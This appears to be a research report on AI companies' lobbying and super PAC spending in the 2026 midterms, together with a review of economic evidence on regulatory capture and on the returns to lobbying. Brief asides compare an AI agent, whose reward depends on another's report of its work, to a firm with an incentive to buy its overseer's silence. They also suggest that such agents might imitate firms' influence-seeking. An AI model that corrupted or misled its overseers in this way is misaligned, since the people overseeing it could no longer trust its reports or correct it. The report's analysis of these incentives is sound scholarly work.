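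The companies lobby on different issues. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on issues that included child safety online, export controls and a bill to make developers pay for their data centres' electricity. OpenAI's issues included copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with each other. Nvidia's included 6G networks, quantum computing and competition policy. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*, Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy described OpenAI and Anthropic as "two companies with different exposure buying down different risks."

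Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a filing that names a subject doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a particular provision, and that the amount spent doesn't show that the spending changed a decision.

### Two super PAC networks

AI money has also gone into elections, mainly through two super PAC networks with opposite aims. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes their positions, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their spending and results in the November 2026 elections.

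| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors include | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists ($25m each); Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive ($1m) |
| Spending | At least $54m | More than $63m, by its own count |
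| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the report | 10 of 17 |

A tracker run by the writer Molly White has a lower count, $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the difference may be that it covers only congressional races, since Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

Much of the money came from individuals rather than companies. Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million but backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it went to elections. Meta has put $65 million into its own super PACs, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). An executive's personal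 gift may reflect his own convictions as well as his company's interests, so it is weaker evidence of what firms do for profit than a lobbying budget is.

The two networks opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if Leading the Future's spending caused the defeat, it did not replace Bores with an opponent of regulation.

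Leading the Future's success rate of 85%, against 59% for Public First, mostly reflects which candidates it chose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, which two super PACs linked to Leading the Future used to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

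A winning candidate may not vote as the donors hope. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida. He won and then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left and said it planned to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

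## How does a regulator come to serve the industry it regulates?

Legislatures write laws and mostly leave agencies to apply them. Agency officials decide which patents to grant, how much profit an electricity company may earn and whether a bank is sound. These decisions can matter as much to a firm as the law itself, and few voters hear of them.

### Regulation as something an industry buys

Economists once tended to assume that governments regulated industries to protect the public, and to treat favours to industry as mistakes. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Governments can coerce people, which no firm can lawfully do, and he listed four ways in which an industry might want to use that power:

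- Subsidies. By 1968 the US government had paid domestic airlines $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies, which they could collect without carrying mail.
- Control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.
- Help against substitutes, and for products that sell alongside one's own. Butter producers would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
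- Price-fixing. A ban on paying interest on current accounts saved banks from having to compete for those deposits.

Stigler thought most industries would rather have control over who can enter the industry than receive cash. Limits on oil imports cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but new refiners would have entered the industry to claim a share of it, while the existing ones could keep the import quotas to themselves.

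In return, the industry offers a political party votes and resources, such as campaign money, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Stigler also guessed that some of the payment goes to legislators privately. He suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because any company can reward them by sending business to their law firms, whereas it would have to bribe a doctor. The public puts up with the result because, as Olson argued, each customer loses too little to make organising worthwhile.

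The industry doesn't get everything it wants, because small firms and outsiders also have political influence. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs, while the largest could import only 3.8%.

Stigler tested the theory on truck weights. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks. Railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted low limits, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. He therefore expected higher limits in states with more trucks on farms, with longer average rail journeys, where trucks competed less with railways, and with better roads, which heavy trucks would damage less. The data fit these predictions. For four-wheel trucks, an extra 100 miles on the average rail journey was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. He called all three factors significant, but for six-wheel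 trucks his estimate for road quality is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Texas and Louisiana favored railways more blatantly. They allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

A state that wanted only to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones, so that result doesn't favor Stigler's theory over the older view. The result for rail journeys is harder to explain without the railways' influence.

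Stigler's other test looked at when each state first licensed 11 occupations, from barbers to lawyers. He expected large occupations, and those concentrated in cities, to be licensed earlier. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all with the expected sign, but he said the results were not robust. He also found that licensed professions earned more than unlicensed ones, $8,741 a year against $5,768, and assumed that they had done so before licensing. Licensing may have caused some of the difference by keeping competitors out.

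Both tests are about rules that states adopted, and they show little about how officials behave once a rule is in place.

### Balancing producers against consumers

Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman pointed out in 1976 that consumers vote too, so a politician who wants to stay in office won't give an industry everything it wants. In an invented market, a product costs $10 to make, and customers would buy 20 million at that price and a million fewer for each dollar added to it. A monopolist would charge $20 and earn a profit of $100 million.

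If a politician lets the price rise from $10 to $11, producers gain $19 million and customers lose $19.5 million. If he lets it rise from $19 to $20, producers gain only $1 million more and customers lose another $10.5 million. Suppose producers, because they are organised, give him twice as much support for each dollar they gain as customers withdraw for each dollar they lose. He then gets the most support at a price of about $16.70. However much weight he gives the producers, he keeps the price below $20, because the last few cents bring them almost nothing while customers still lose.

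If the industry is already a monopoly, the same politician has a reason to bring the price down, since a cut from $20 to $19 costs the firm $1 million and gives customers $10.5 million. The same motives can therefore lead a politician to help a competitive industry, such as trucking, and hurt a natural monopoly, such as electricity supply. This also means that a price above cost doesn't show that the industry wholly controls the agency.

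### What the regulator knows and the legislature doesn't

Stigler and Peltzman mostly treated the government as one body. In 1991 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model that separates the legislature from the agency. In their model, the agency exists because the legislature can't tell how cheaply a firm could do its work, and the firm can gain by persuading the agency not to report what it learns.

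Simplified, with invented figures, it works like this:

1. A firm will build a power line. It may be able to do so for $80 million or only for $100 million, and it alone knows which.
2. The legislature needs the line. If it learns nothing more, it has to offer $100 million, and a firm that can build for $80 million keeps $20 million.
3. An agency investigates. Sometimes it finds proof that the firm can build for $80 million, and sometimes it finds nothing. It can hide proof but can't invent it.
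4. If the agency reports proof, the legislature pays $80 million and the firm's $20 million disappears. The firm would therefore pay up to $20 million for silence.
5. Secret favours are wasteful. If a dollar's worth of benefit to the official costs the firm two dollars, because it has to arrive as a well-paid job or a consulting contract, the most the official can get is worth $10 million.
6. The legislature can outbid the firm by rewarding a report of low costs with $10 million, perhaps in bonuses or a bigger budget. It then pays $90 million in all, which is still less than $100 million.

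The legislature could instead reduce the firm's profit from hiding a low cost by paying $50 million plus half of whatever the firm spends. A firm that builds for $80 million then receives $90 million and keeps $10 million. The official's silence is worth half as much to the firm, so the reward for reporting can also be halved. But the firm now keeps only 50 cents of each dollar it saves, so it has less reason to economise. The threat of capture therefore costs the public money even when nobody takes a bribe, because the legislature must either fund rewards or weaken the firm's incentive to save.

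The model also suggests that the risk of capture rises with the value of what the official could conceal, and falls when favours are harder to deliver, for instance because the law bars officials from joining the industry for some years. An AI agent whose reward depends on somebody else's report of its work is in roughly the same position as the firm.

### What would count as proof

A regulator who agrees with an industry may simply think the industry is right. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argued that scholars diagnosed capture too readily. They set a stricter standard, under which a researcher must explain what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended and caused this shift.

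They also distinguished strong from weak capture. In strong capture the public would be better off with no regulation, while in weak capture the industry skews the rules in its favor but the public still gains from having them. Stigler's airline board might be a case of strong capture. An agency that inspects mines too gently is more likely a case of weak capture, because closing it would make matters worse.

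The industry's intent matters most to the precedent argument, which depends on firms having sought influence. If a regulator became lenient for her own reasons, she would still serve the industry, but her leniency would not be evidence that profit leads firms to seek influence.

### Jobs after office

Officials often go to work for the firms they regulated, and they may be lenient beforehand to improve their chances of being hired. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, tested this with patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Examiners with two years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and those with a law degree can start at as much as $160,000 at a law firm that files patents. The cover sheet of every application's correspondence names the law firm, so examiners know which firm they are dealing with.

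A study of patent examiners linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. The patent office assigns applications within each specialist group roughly at random, so examiners couldn't pick easy ones from firms they liked. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The estimate stays within that range when the same examiner's decisions are compared across firms, which rules out the explanation that examiners who later become lawyers are more lenient with everyone. It also holds after allowing for some firms filing better applications.

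That leaves the possibility that an examiner came to admire a particular firm, treated it well and then applied to work there. Several further results count against it:

- Examiners were also lenient towards firms in the same postcode as the one that hired them, where they might have hoped to work. They granted these firms 6.2% to 11% more patents.
- The leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring. Law firms took on three times as many examiners in 2005 as in 2009.
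- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near the college they had attended, which is where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such pattern.

The extra patents also seem to have been of lower quality. Other inventors cited a patent 21% to 27% less often if the firm behind it later hired the examiner who granted it.

This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job changes decisions, but weaker evidence of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because it doesn't show that the law firms sought lenient treatment. The firms had good reason to want former examiners anyway, for their knowledge. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results don't imply any explicit agreement, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern in the data. If either is the cause, a firm can receive favours from its regulator without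 having sought them.

They also decline to recommend a ban on such moves. A ban might keep talented people from becoming examiners, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

In other agencies, the prospect of a job may make officials tougher. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, in which law firms that defend accused companies hired the harsher prosecutors. Prosecutors who expect such hiring have a reason to be tough. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that whether movement between government and industry is desirable can depend on the agency.

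### Connections that end when a senator leaves

People also move from government into lobbying, where they may be selling expertise or access to former colleagues. Lobbyists with federal experience brought in 56% of lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008, which is consistent with either explanation. To separate the two, *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) examines how the income of lobbyists who had worked for a member of Congress changed when that member left office. These lobbyists lost a contact but kept their expertise, so a drop in income would suggest that clients had been paying for access.

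The study identified 233 lobbyists whose former employers had left Congress, 88 from the Senate and 145 from the House, and compared them with lobbyists of the same party and chamber whose former employers had stayed. When a senator left, the connected lobbyist's revenue fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former staffer. This is close to the 23% that de Figueiredo and Richter give. The fall came within six months, with no trend beforehand, and did not reverse.

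Losing a member of the House had a smaller effect, which was not distinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that clients pay for access to power, because representatives are more numerous than senators and individually less powerful. The losses were also concentrated among lobbyists whose former employers had sat on the committees that control taxes and spending, which fits the same idea. Lobbyists connected to members outside those committees had no detectable losses.

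The study doesn't show what the firms got for their money. A firm might pay for a meeting that changes nothing, or the senator might have listened to the same argument from a stranger. The study is also indirect evidence about capture, since Congress is not a regulator, though it controls regulators' budgets and powers.

### Leniency that nobody bought

US banking allows an unusually clean comparison between two regulators who apply the same rules to the same firms. Since the 1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule set in advance by law. Each examination ends in a rating of the bank's health. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings the two supervisors gave the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the data covered banks with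 less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors, who partly undid this by raising ratings more often. Federal and state examinations were assigned by date, so the difference can't be because federal supervisors visited weaker banks. The difference in ratings was largest in the score for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgment. After a federal examination, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital. The researchers take this to mean that federal supervisors made banks deal with problems they had been putting off.

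Lenient state supervision seems to have done harm. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay the money the government lent them in the 2008 crisis. A bank was more likely to get into severe trouble if its state supervisor had been unusually generous to it.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank supervisors were most lenient when the local economy was weak, and that unemployment explained more of the leniency than anything else they tested. Some states also lacked the money and trained staff to supervise banks properly. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, and they counted the hope of a job in banking as corruption. An earlier draft of their paper had listed capture by industry as part of the explanation.

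A state supervisor who spares a bank because closing it would hurt the town serves the industry, at least for a while, but she may have no interest in pleasing bankers. Carpenter and Moss require evidence of intent, so by their standard this alone would not show capture. The same study of bank supervisors also found something closer to influence-seeking. Banks' choices about which state to enter or move to were related to how lenient its supervisors were compared with federal ones, and a bank that can choose a lenient regulator doesn't need to persuade a strict one.

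### Through the politicians who appoint the regulator

A firm can also influence an agency through the politicians who choose its leaders. In most US states, the governor appoints and the legislature approves the commissioners who set electricity prices. Their most valuable decision for a utility is what return on equity to allow, which is the rate of profit the utility may earn on its shareholders' money. There is no agreed way to calculate the right rate, so commissioners have a lot of discretion.

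From 1935 to 2005, a federal law barred the holding companies that owned many electric utilities from giving company money to political campaigns. Its repeal made such gifts legal in 30 states, while the other 20 still banned them under state law. *Power Play* (Van Orden, 2023) compares utilities in the two groups. After the repeal, utilities in the 30 states increased their donations by about $46,000 a year each relative to the others, more than doubling them, and state utility commissions allowed them returns 0.4 percentage points higher, worth roughly $4 million a year to each utility.

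The repeal also set off a wave of mergers, which might have changed the returns that utilities needed. To check for this, Van Orden compared utilities in different states that had the same parent company, and the result held. Donations and returns both rose most in states with no limit on corporate gifts and in states where the legislature had a say in choosing commissioners, as one would expect if donations influenced regulators through politicians. The effect was also stronger under Democratic governors, whom he assumes to be less friendly to utilities and therefore more worth persuading.

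Other industries may differ. Van Orden cites a study by Fouirnaies and Fowler, who found that looser rules on campaign money did not get insurance companies better treatment from regulators.

Ohio provides a case of outright bribery. In 2019 its legislature passed a law that made electricity customers subsidise two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, a large utility. Federal prosecutors later found that FirstEnergy and its subsidiary had given about $60 million to a political group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the state's House of Representatives. In 2021 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $230 million to settle the federal charge against it. It admitted paying $4.3 million to a firm owned by Sam Randazzo, shortly before he became chairman of the state's utilities commission, in return for his help as chairman. In 2023 a jury convicted Householder, and he received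 a 20-year prison sentence. Randazzo pleaded not guilty to federal bribery and fraud charges and died in 2024 before his trial.

According to Van Orden, FirstEnergy had also donated $1 million to the governor's election, and its executives had dined with him to encourage Randazzo's appointment. Prosecutors built their case on the payments to Householder and Randazzo. The company's admission provides evidence of intent, which the patent and banking studies lack, but it exists only because investigators could obtain private messages and bank records. Legal favours leave less evidence. Ohio's legislature repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021.

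### Facts that only the industry has

Officials who want nothing from an industry may still need its help to understand it, and this need may be greatest in a new and technical field such as AI. The industry can slant the facts it provides. It can also send an agency so much technical material that only well-funded groups can keep up. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the latter information capture.

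For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials attend to, thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the control of information. The experts worried mostly that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none. Their answers help show where to look, but interviews can't establish how often these kinds of influence occur.

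*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one channel of influence, the written comments that anyone can submit when a US agency proposes a rule or asks for advice. It counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 such proposals and requests about AI. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. This suggests that businesses were not swamping agencies with technical evidence through their comments.

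Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual firms, so some of the industry's detailed work may reach agencies through them. Companies also use lobbying, testimony to Congress and the press, which Tran and colleagues say give industry an enormous advantage over other groups. Citation counts also don't show whether an agency changed its mind. Tran and colleagues cite Love, who found that agencies left a rule's binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

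In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses agencies' dependence on industry to argue against special rules for AI. He argues that agencies lack the expertise to regulate a fast-changing technology, so they will turn to the companies that have it, and large companies will shape rules that keep smaller rivals out. He draws on public choice theory and past technologies, from the printing press to video games, but does not measure AI companies' influence.

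The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared too little regulation, while Dickinson fears regulation that large firms have designed. Both could be right about different firms, since a strict rule burdens a company that would have to change its practices and gives an advantage to one that already complies. This makes capture hard to recognise, because neither a weak rule nor a strict one is evidence of it. Researchers would need to know what each company wanted beforehand and what the agency would have done without the companies' influence.

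### Industries that lost their regulators

Stigler's two best-known examples of entry control were airlines and trucking. Within a decade of his article, Congress had deregulated the airlines (1978) and much of trucking (1980). Most of the large airlines opposed the change, with United the main exception. The truckers' trade association and the Teamsters, the union that represented many truck drivers, fought trucking deregulation. Stigler's theory most clearly predicts that the industry will win contests like these, where each customer has little at stake.

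The agencies helped bring about deregulation. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977, let airlines cut fares and fly new routes before Congress had changed the law. Senator Edward Kennedy had already held hearings at which witnesses compared fares on flights between states, which the board controlled, with the much lower fares on flights within California and Texas, which it didn't. This simple comparison gave voters a reason to care and politicians something to gain from taking their side.

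Defenders of the economic theory can reply that the airlines had little left to protect. They could not compete on price, so they competed by flying more often with half-empty planes, and the cost ate into the profits that regulation was supposed to guarantee. This argument is much less convincing for trucking. Stigler's figures show that the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while road freight grew enormously, and firms wanting to enter paid high prices for existing licences. After 1980 the government granted new licences freely, the number of carriers more than doubled within ten years, and companies had to write off the value of their old licences.

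## How much does a dollar spent on lobbying return?

The return on lobbying is what a firm gained because it lobbied, divided by what it spent. Researchers can find the spending in public reports and can sometimes put a value on the favour the firm received from government. They can't observe what the firm would have got without lobbying, and most of the disagreement about returns comes from how they estimate it.

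Returns to lobbying can look high when estimates ignore the differences between those who lobby and those who don't. *The Returns to Lobbying* cites a newspaper's calculation that 44 local governments got back $18.41 for every dollar they spent on one lobbying firm between 2001 and 2006. Two Florida cities among the clients received $13 million in earmarks (grants that Congress sets aside for a named recipient), while Florida cities of similar size without lobbyists on retainer received none. But a city with a project that Congress would gladly fund has more reason to hire a lobbyist than a city with nothing to propose. Because of this difference, which economists call the selection problem, comparing the two groups doesn't show what lobbying caused.

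Firms probably lobby on proposals that already have a real chance of becoming law, so comparing those proposals with the ones they ignore can make lobbying look more effective than it is. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) followed 538 energy proposals through Congress in 2007 and 2008 and recorded which of four industry groups lobbied on each. None of the 78 proposals that all four groups ignored became law, while 22.9% of the 188 that all four lobbied on did. But proposals with lobbyists on both sides passed more often (13.8%) than proposals with only supporters lobbying (8.4%), and the opponents' lobbying can't have helped them pass.

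One remedy is an instrument, meaning something that changes how much a firm lobbies but has no other connection with what the firm gains. If a coin toss decided which firms could hire a lobbyist, the winners would be no different from the rest on average, so any systematic difference in their later tax bills would be due to the lobbying. Real instruments are not as random as a coin toss, so they may be connected with a firm's gains in other ways.

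### Average and marginal returns

Even with the selection problem solved, "the return" can mean either the average return per dollar or the marginal return, which is the gain from the last dollar. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to a firm. The firm's first $1 million of lobbying raises the chance of getting the rule by 10 percentage points, its second by 2 points and its third by 1 point. The firm has spent $3 million for an expected gain of $13 million, an average return of $4.33 per dollar. The third million added only $1 million to the expected gain, so the marginal return is about $1, and by the investment rule the firm is right to stop there.

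Researchers also differ in whether they subtract the dollar spent when they report the return. In this example, the firm gets back $4.33 per dollar, a net return of 333%.

### The tax holiday at $220 a dollar

Alexander and colleagues could measure the gain from the 2004 tax holiday unusually well because companies disclosed in their audited accounts how much foreign profit they had brought home. A blog post, *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), reproduces the calculation from their paper. Of 476 listed companies with usable figures, 93 had lobbied for the low rate. Those 93 spent $282.7 million on lobbying and brought home $208 billion. They saved $62.5 billion in tax, or about $221 for each dollar of lobbying.

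The estimated tax saving is probably too high. It comes to 30 cents for each dollar brought home, almost exactly the difference between the normal rate of 35% and the holiday rate of 5.25%. A company would save that much only if it had paid no tax abroad, because the United States gave companies credit for foreign tax. Chen and colleagues put the foreign tax rate of the median firm in their sample at 25.59%. Such a firm would normally owe the US government about 9.4 cents on each dollar, and the holiday removed 85% of that, a saving of 8 cents. At 8 cents, the 93 companies would have saved $16.6 billion, or $59 per dollar of lobbying. Companies that lobbied may have kept their profits in places with lower taxes than the median firm did, so the true return could well lie between $59 and $221 per dollar.

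A larger problem is that the calculation counts the whole saving as a return on lobbying. The other 383 companies brought home $90 billion at the same low rate without lobbying for it. Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million on lobbying for the holiday and saved more than $2 billion, according to the University of Kansas's announcement of the study, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009). If the rest of the coalition would have won anyway, Eli Lilly's lobbying earned it nothing. If the outcome was in doubt, the lobbying needed to raise the chance of success by only 0.43 of a percentage point to break even. The ratio of $2 billion to $8.52 million is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one is true.

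The well-known rate of return also comes from a campaign that succeeded. In 2011 Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft joined a new coalition to ask for a second holiday. They gave up in March 2012 after spending $760,000, according to Chen and colleagues, and got no return on it.

### The tax holiday at $32 a dollar

Chen and colleagues wanted to know what an extra dollar of lobbying did, and they had to separate lobbying for the holiday from everything else a firm lobbies about. They studied 511 firms that had operations abroad and a PAC. Their method has four steps:

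1. For each firm, find the member of Congress who received the most money from its PAC in 2001–2002, before the holiday was a realistic prospect, and look up how conservative that member was on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). This score is the instrument. Conservatives tend to favour lower taxes anyway, so a firm with a conservative ally should need to lobby less.
2. Use the score and nine financial measures to predict how much each firm's lobbying rose between 2001–2002 and 2003–2004.
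3. Estimate how the money a firm brought home, as a share of its assets, varied with the predicted rise.
4. Convert the result into tax. A rise of $1 million in lobbying goes with bringing home an extra 7.9% of assets, which is $404 million for a firm of median size ($5.09 billion in assets). At 8 cents on the dollar, the firm saves $32.35 million.

They present this as an upper bound, because firms may also have spent money on the issue in earlier years. But the figure is for a firm with the median foreign tax rate. By the same arithmetic, a firm at the 25th percentile, which paid 11.38% abroad, would save about $81 million. The "median firm" is also median only in size, since more than half the firms in the sample reported no lobbying in 2003–2004, and more than half repatriated no earnings.

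The $32.35 figure is also an average over the first extra million dollars. Chen and colleagues used the cube root of spending in their equations because a few firms spend far more than the rest. The cube root means that each further dollar adds less to the estimated tax saving. Taken literally, their formula gives $323,500 in tax saved for the first extra dollar and about $11 for the last dollar of the million.

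The instrument, allies' ideology, is the weakest part of the method. It is only useful if it has a clear effect on lobbying, and a standard test for this requires a score of at least 8.94. The score for the rise in lobbying was 2.79. When Chen and colleagues instead used each firm's total lobbying in 2003–2004, the score was 39.59, and the tax saved per $1 million of lobbying fell to $7.21 million. This better-supported estimate is less than a quarter of the headline one.

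The two estimates differ so much because an estimate made with one instrument is a fraction. The numerator is how much the money brought home varies with the ally's ideology, and the denominator is how much lobbying varies with it. Chen and colleagues ran six versions, using three measures of political spending, each as an increase and as a total. Multiplying out their published estimates shows that in all six, the firm brought home less money, by about 1% of its assets, for each point by which its ally was more conservative. The numerator is therefore the same in every version, and only the denominator changes. When the denominator is small and uncertain, the estimate is large and uncertain. The six versions therefore amount to one piece of evidence, which is marginal by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

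Ideology might also be linked to foreign profits by some route other than lobbying. Alexander and colleagues found that a firm's industry and size were the best predictors of how much it brought home, and the nine financial measures don't include industry. If drug companies tend to have different allies in Congress from oil companies, the score would partly reflect which firms had money abroad. It is also hard to explain how one firm's extra lobbying could make it bring home $404 million more, when the low rate was open to every company whether or not it had lobbied. A simpler explanation is that firms with more money abroad lobbied more, and an instrument this weak can't rule that out.

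Still, the exercise shows how much selection can matter. Without the instrument, the same calculation on total lobbying gives a return of $21.6 million per $1 million spent, three times the estimate with the instrument.

### Energy policy: tiny effects on large stakes

Kang's study of energy policy covers 538 proposals, including those that failed. They range from tax credits for solar power to limits on mercury from coal plants, and only 45 became law. Kang tracked each proposal separately from the bill that contained it, because Congress moves provisions between bills. For example, one bill to extend a solar tax credit failed, but Congress then put the credit into the 2008 bank bailout. A researcher who followed only the bill would have recorded a defeat.

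She grouped the 42 largest lobbying firms and trade associations into four coalitions, for coal, oil and gas, nuclear power and renewables. Lobbying reports give a coalition's total spending and the bills it worked on, but not how much it spent on each proposal. To fill this in, Kang used a version of Tullock's raffle. If π is the chance that a proposal would pass with no lobbying, the chance with lobbying is

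p = (π + F) / (1 + F + A),

where F is the force of the supporters' lobbying and A the force of the opponents'. Each coalition's force is its spending raised to a power γ and multiplied by a constant, with a different constant for supporters and for opponents. With no lobbying, F and A are zero and p is just π.

Kang then assumed that each coalition lobbies on a proposal only if it expects to gain, and spends until its last dollar brings back one dollar. She looked for the values of the constants, γ and the proposals' worth to each coalition that best reproduced which proposals passed, who lobbied on them, and how much each coalition spent in total. She estimated γ at about 0.29, so a coalition that spends ten times as much has almost twice the force.

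Lobbying changed a proposal's chance of passing by 0.05 of a percentage point on average, and by about 0.4 of a point at most. The effect was small partly because about 20% of the two sides' effects cancelled out when both lobbied. But even a coalition with no opposition gets little for its money. The table applies these estimates to a proposal worth $500 million to one coalition. It assumes the most favourable conditions for lobbying, in which nobody else lobbies and the proposal would otherwise be certain to fail (if the coalition supports it) or certain to pass (if the coalition opposes it).

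| Spent | Gain in chance for a supporter | Worth | Gain in chance for an opponent | Worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | $25,000 | 0.12 points | $600,000 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | $85,000 | 0.40 points | $2.0m |
| $3 million | 0.050 points | $250,000 | 1.2 points | $6.0m |

An opponent who spends $3 million can expect to gain $6 million, doubling its money, though this estimate is imprecise and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. A supporter who spends $3 million loses most of it and would break even only on a proposal worth $6 billion.

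Opponents have advantages in Congress. They need to stop a proposal at only one of several stages, while supporters have to win at all of them, and opponents can always point to the unknown consequences of change. Baumgartner and colleagues, who interviewed advocates on 98 randomly chosen issues, concluded that lobbying had little effect on policy and that it was easier to defend existing policy than to change it. However, Kang reports that the gap between supporters and opponents could disappear when she used a different formula for a proposal's chance of passing, so the size of the gap depends on the model.

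Lobbying was still profitable because the proposals were worth so much. The average net return was 137% to 152%, depending on the coalition. The coal coalition valued the average proposal at $802 million and spent $291,588 on each one it lobbied on. To earn a 146% net return, it needed an expected gain of about $717,000, which takes less than a tenth of a percentage point increase in the chance of the outcome it wanted. In a summary for general readers, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), Kang puts the total value of the proposals to the major oil companies at more than $400 billion and their lobbying at $160 million. Dividing the first figure by the second, as people did with the tax holiday, gives $2,500 per dollar, but Kang estimates that oil and gas lobbying returned about $2.50 per dollar, including the original dollar.

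The size of that return depends heavily on Kang's assumptions. When effects are this small, the last dollar a coalition spends adds about γ, or 29%, as much to its chances as its average dollar does. Kang assumes that firms maximise profit, which means a coalition spends until its last dollar returns $1. Its average dollar must then return about $3.50, whatever the proposal is worth. Subtracting the dollar spent leaves about $2.50, and Kang also subtracts a fixed cost of starting work on each proposal, which brings the return down to her figures. She therefore inferred the 137% return from how firms chose to spend and did not observe it.

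This limits how far the result can support the precedent argument. Step 3 is that firms spend money on influence because it raises profit, and Kang assumes this to measure how much it does. Her estimates give some independent support to step 2, since the model reproduces the data fairly well and the values she could check look reasonable. For example, she estimates that the average proposal directly affecting the renewables coalition was worth $770 million to it, and 27 of the proposals, mostly for renewable energy, authorised an average of $736 million in federal spending.

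A firm could hardly learn from its own experience whether its lobbying works. About 8% of proposals pass, and lobbying changes this by 0.05 of a percentage point. By a standard statistical calculation, a firm would need to compare more than four million proposals it had lobbied on with as many similar ones it had left alone to detect the difference reliably. Firms must therefore lobby on the basis of reasoning, advice or habit. An AI agent that learned only from its own results would have the same difficulty, at least with this kind of lobbying, though agents could also reason or copy what firms do.

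Kang warns that her result does not mean a ban on lobbying would change little, because she measured only what happens to proposals after they are introduced. Lobbyists may also influence which proposals Congress considers, and their presence in Washington may deter some from being introduced. To check whether lobbying helped failed proposals pass later, she followed the 493 failures for four more years. Only two became law, both of them measures to prevent oil spills that Congress passed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

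### University earmarks and the right committee member

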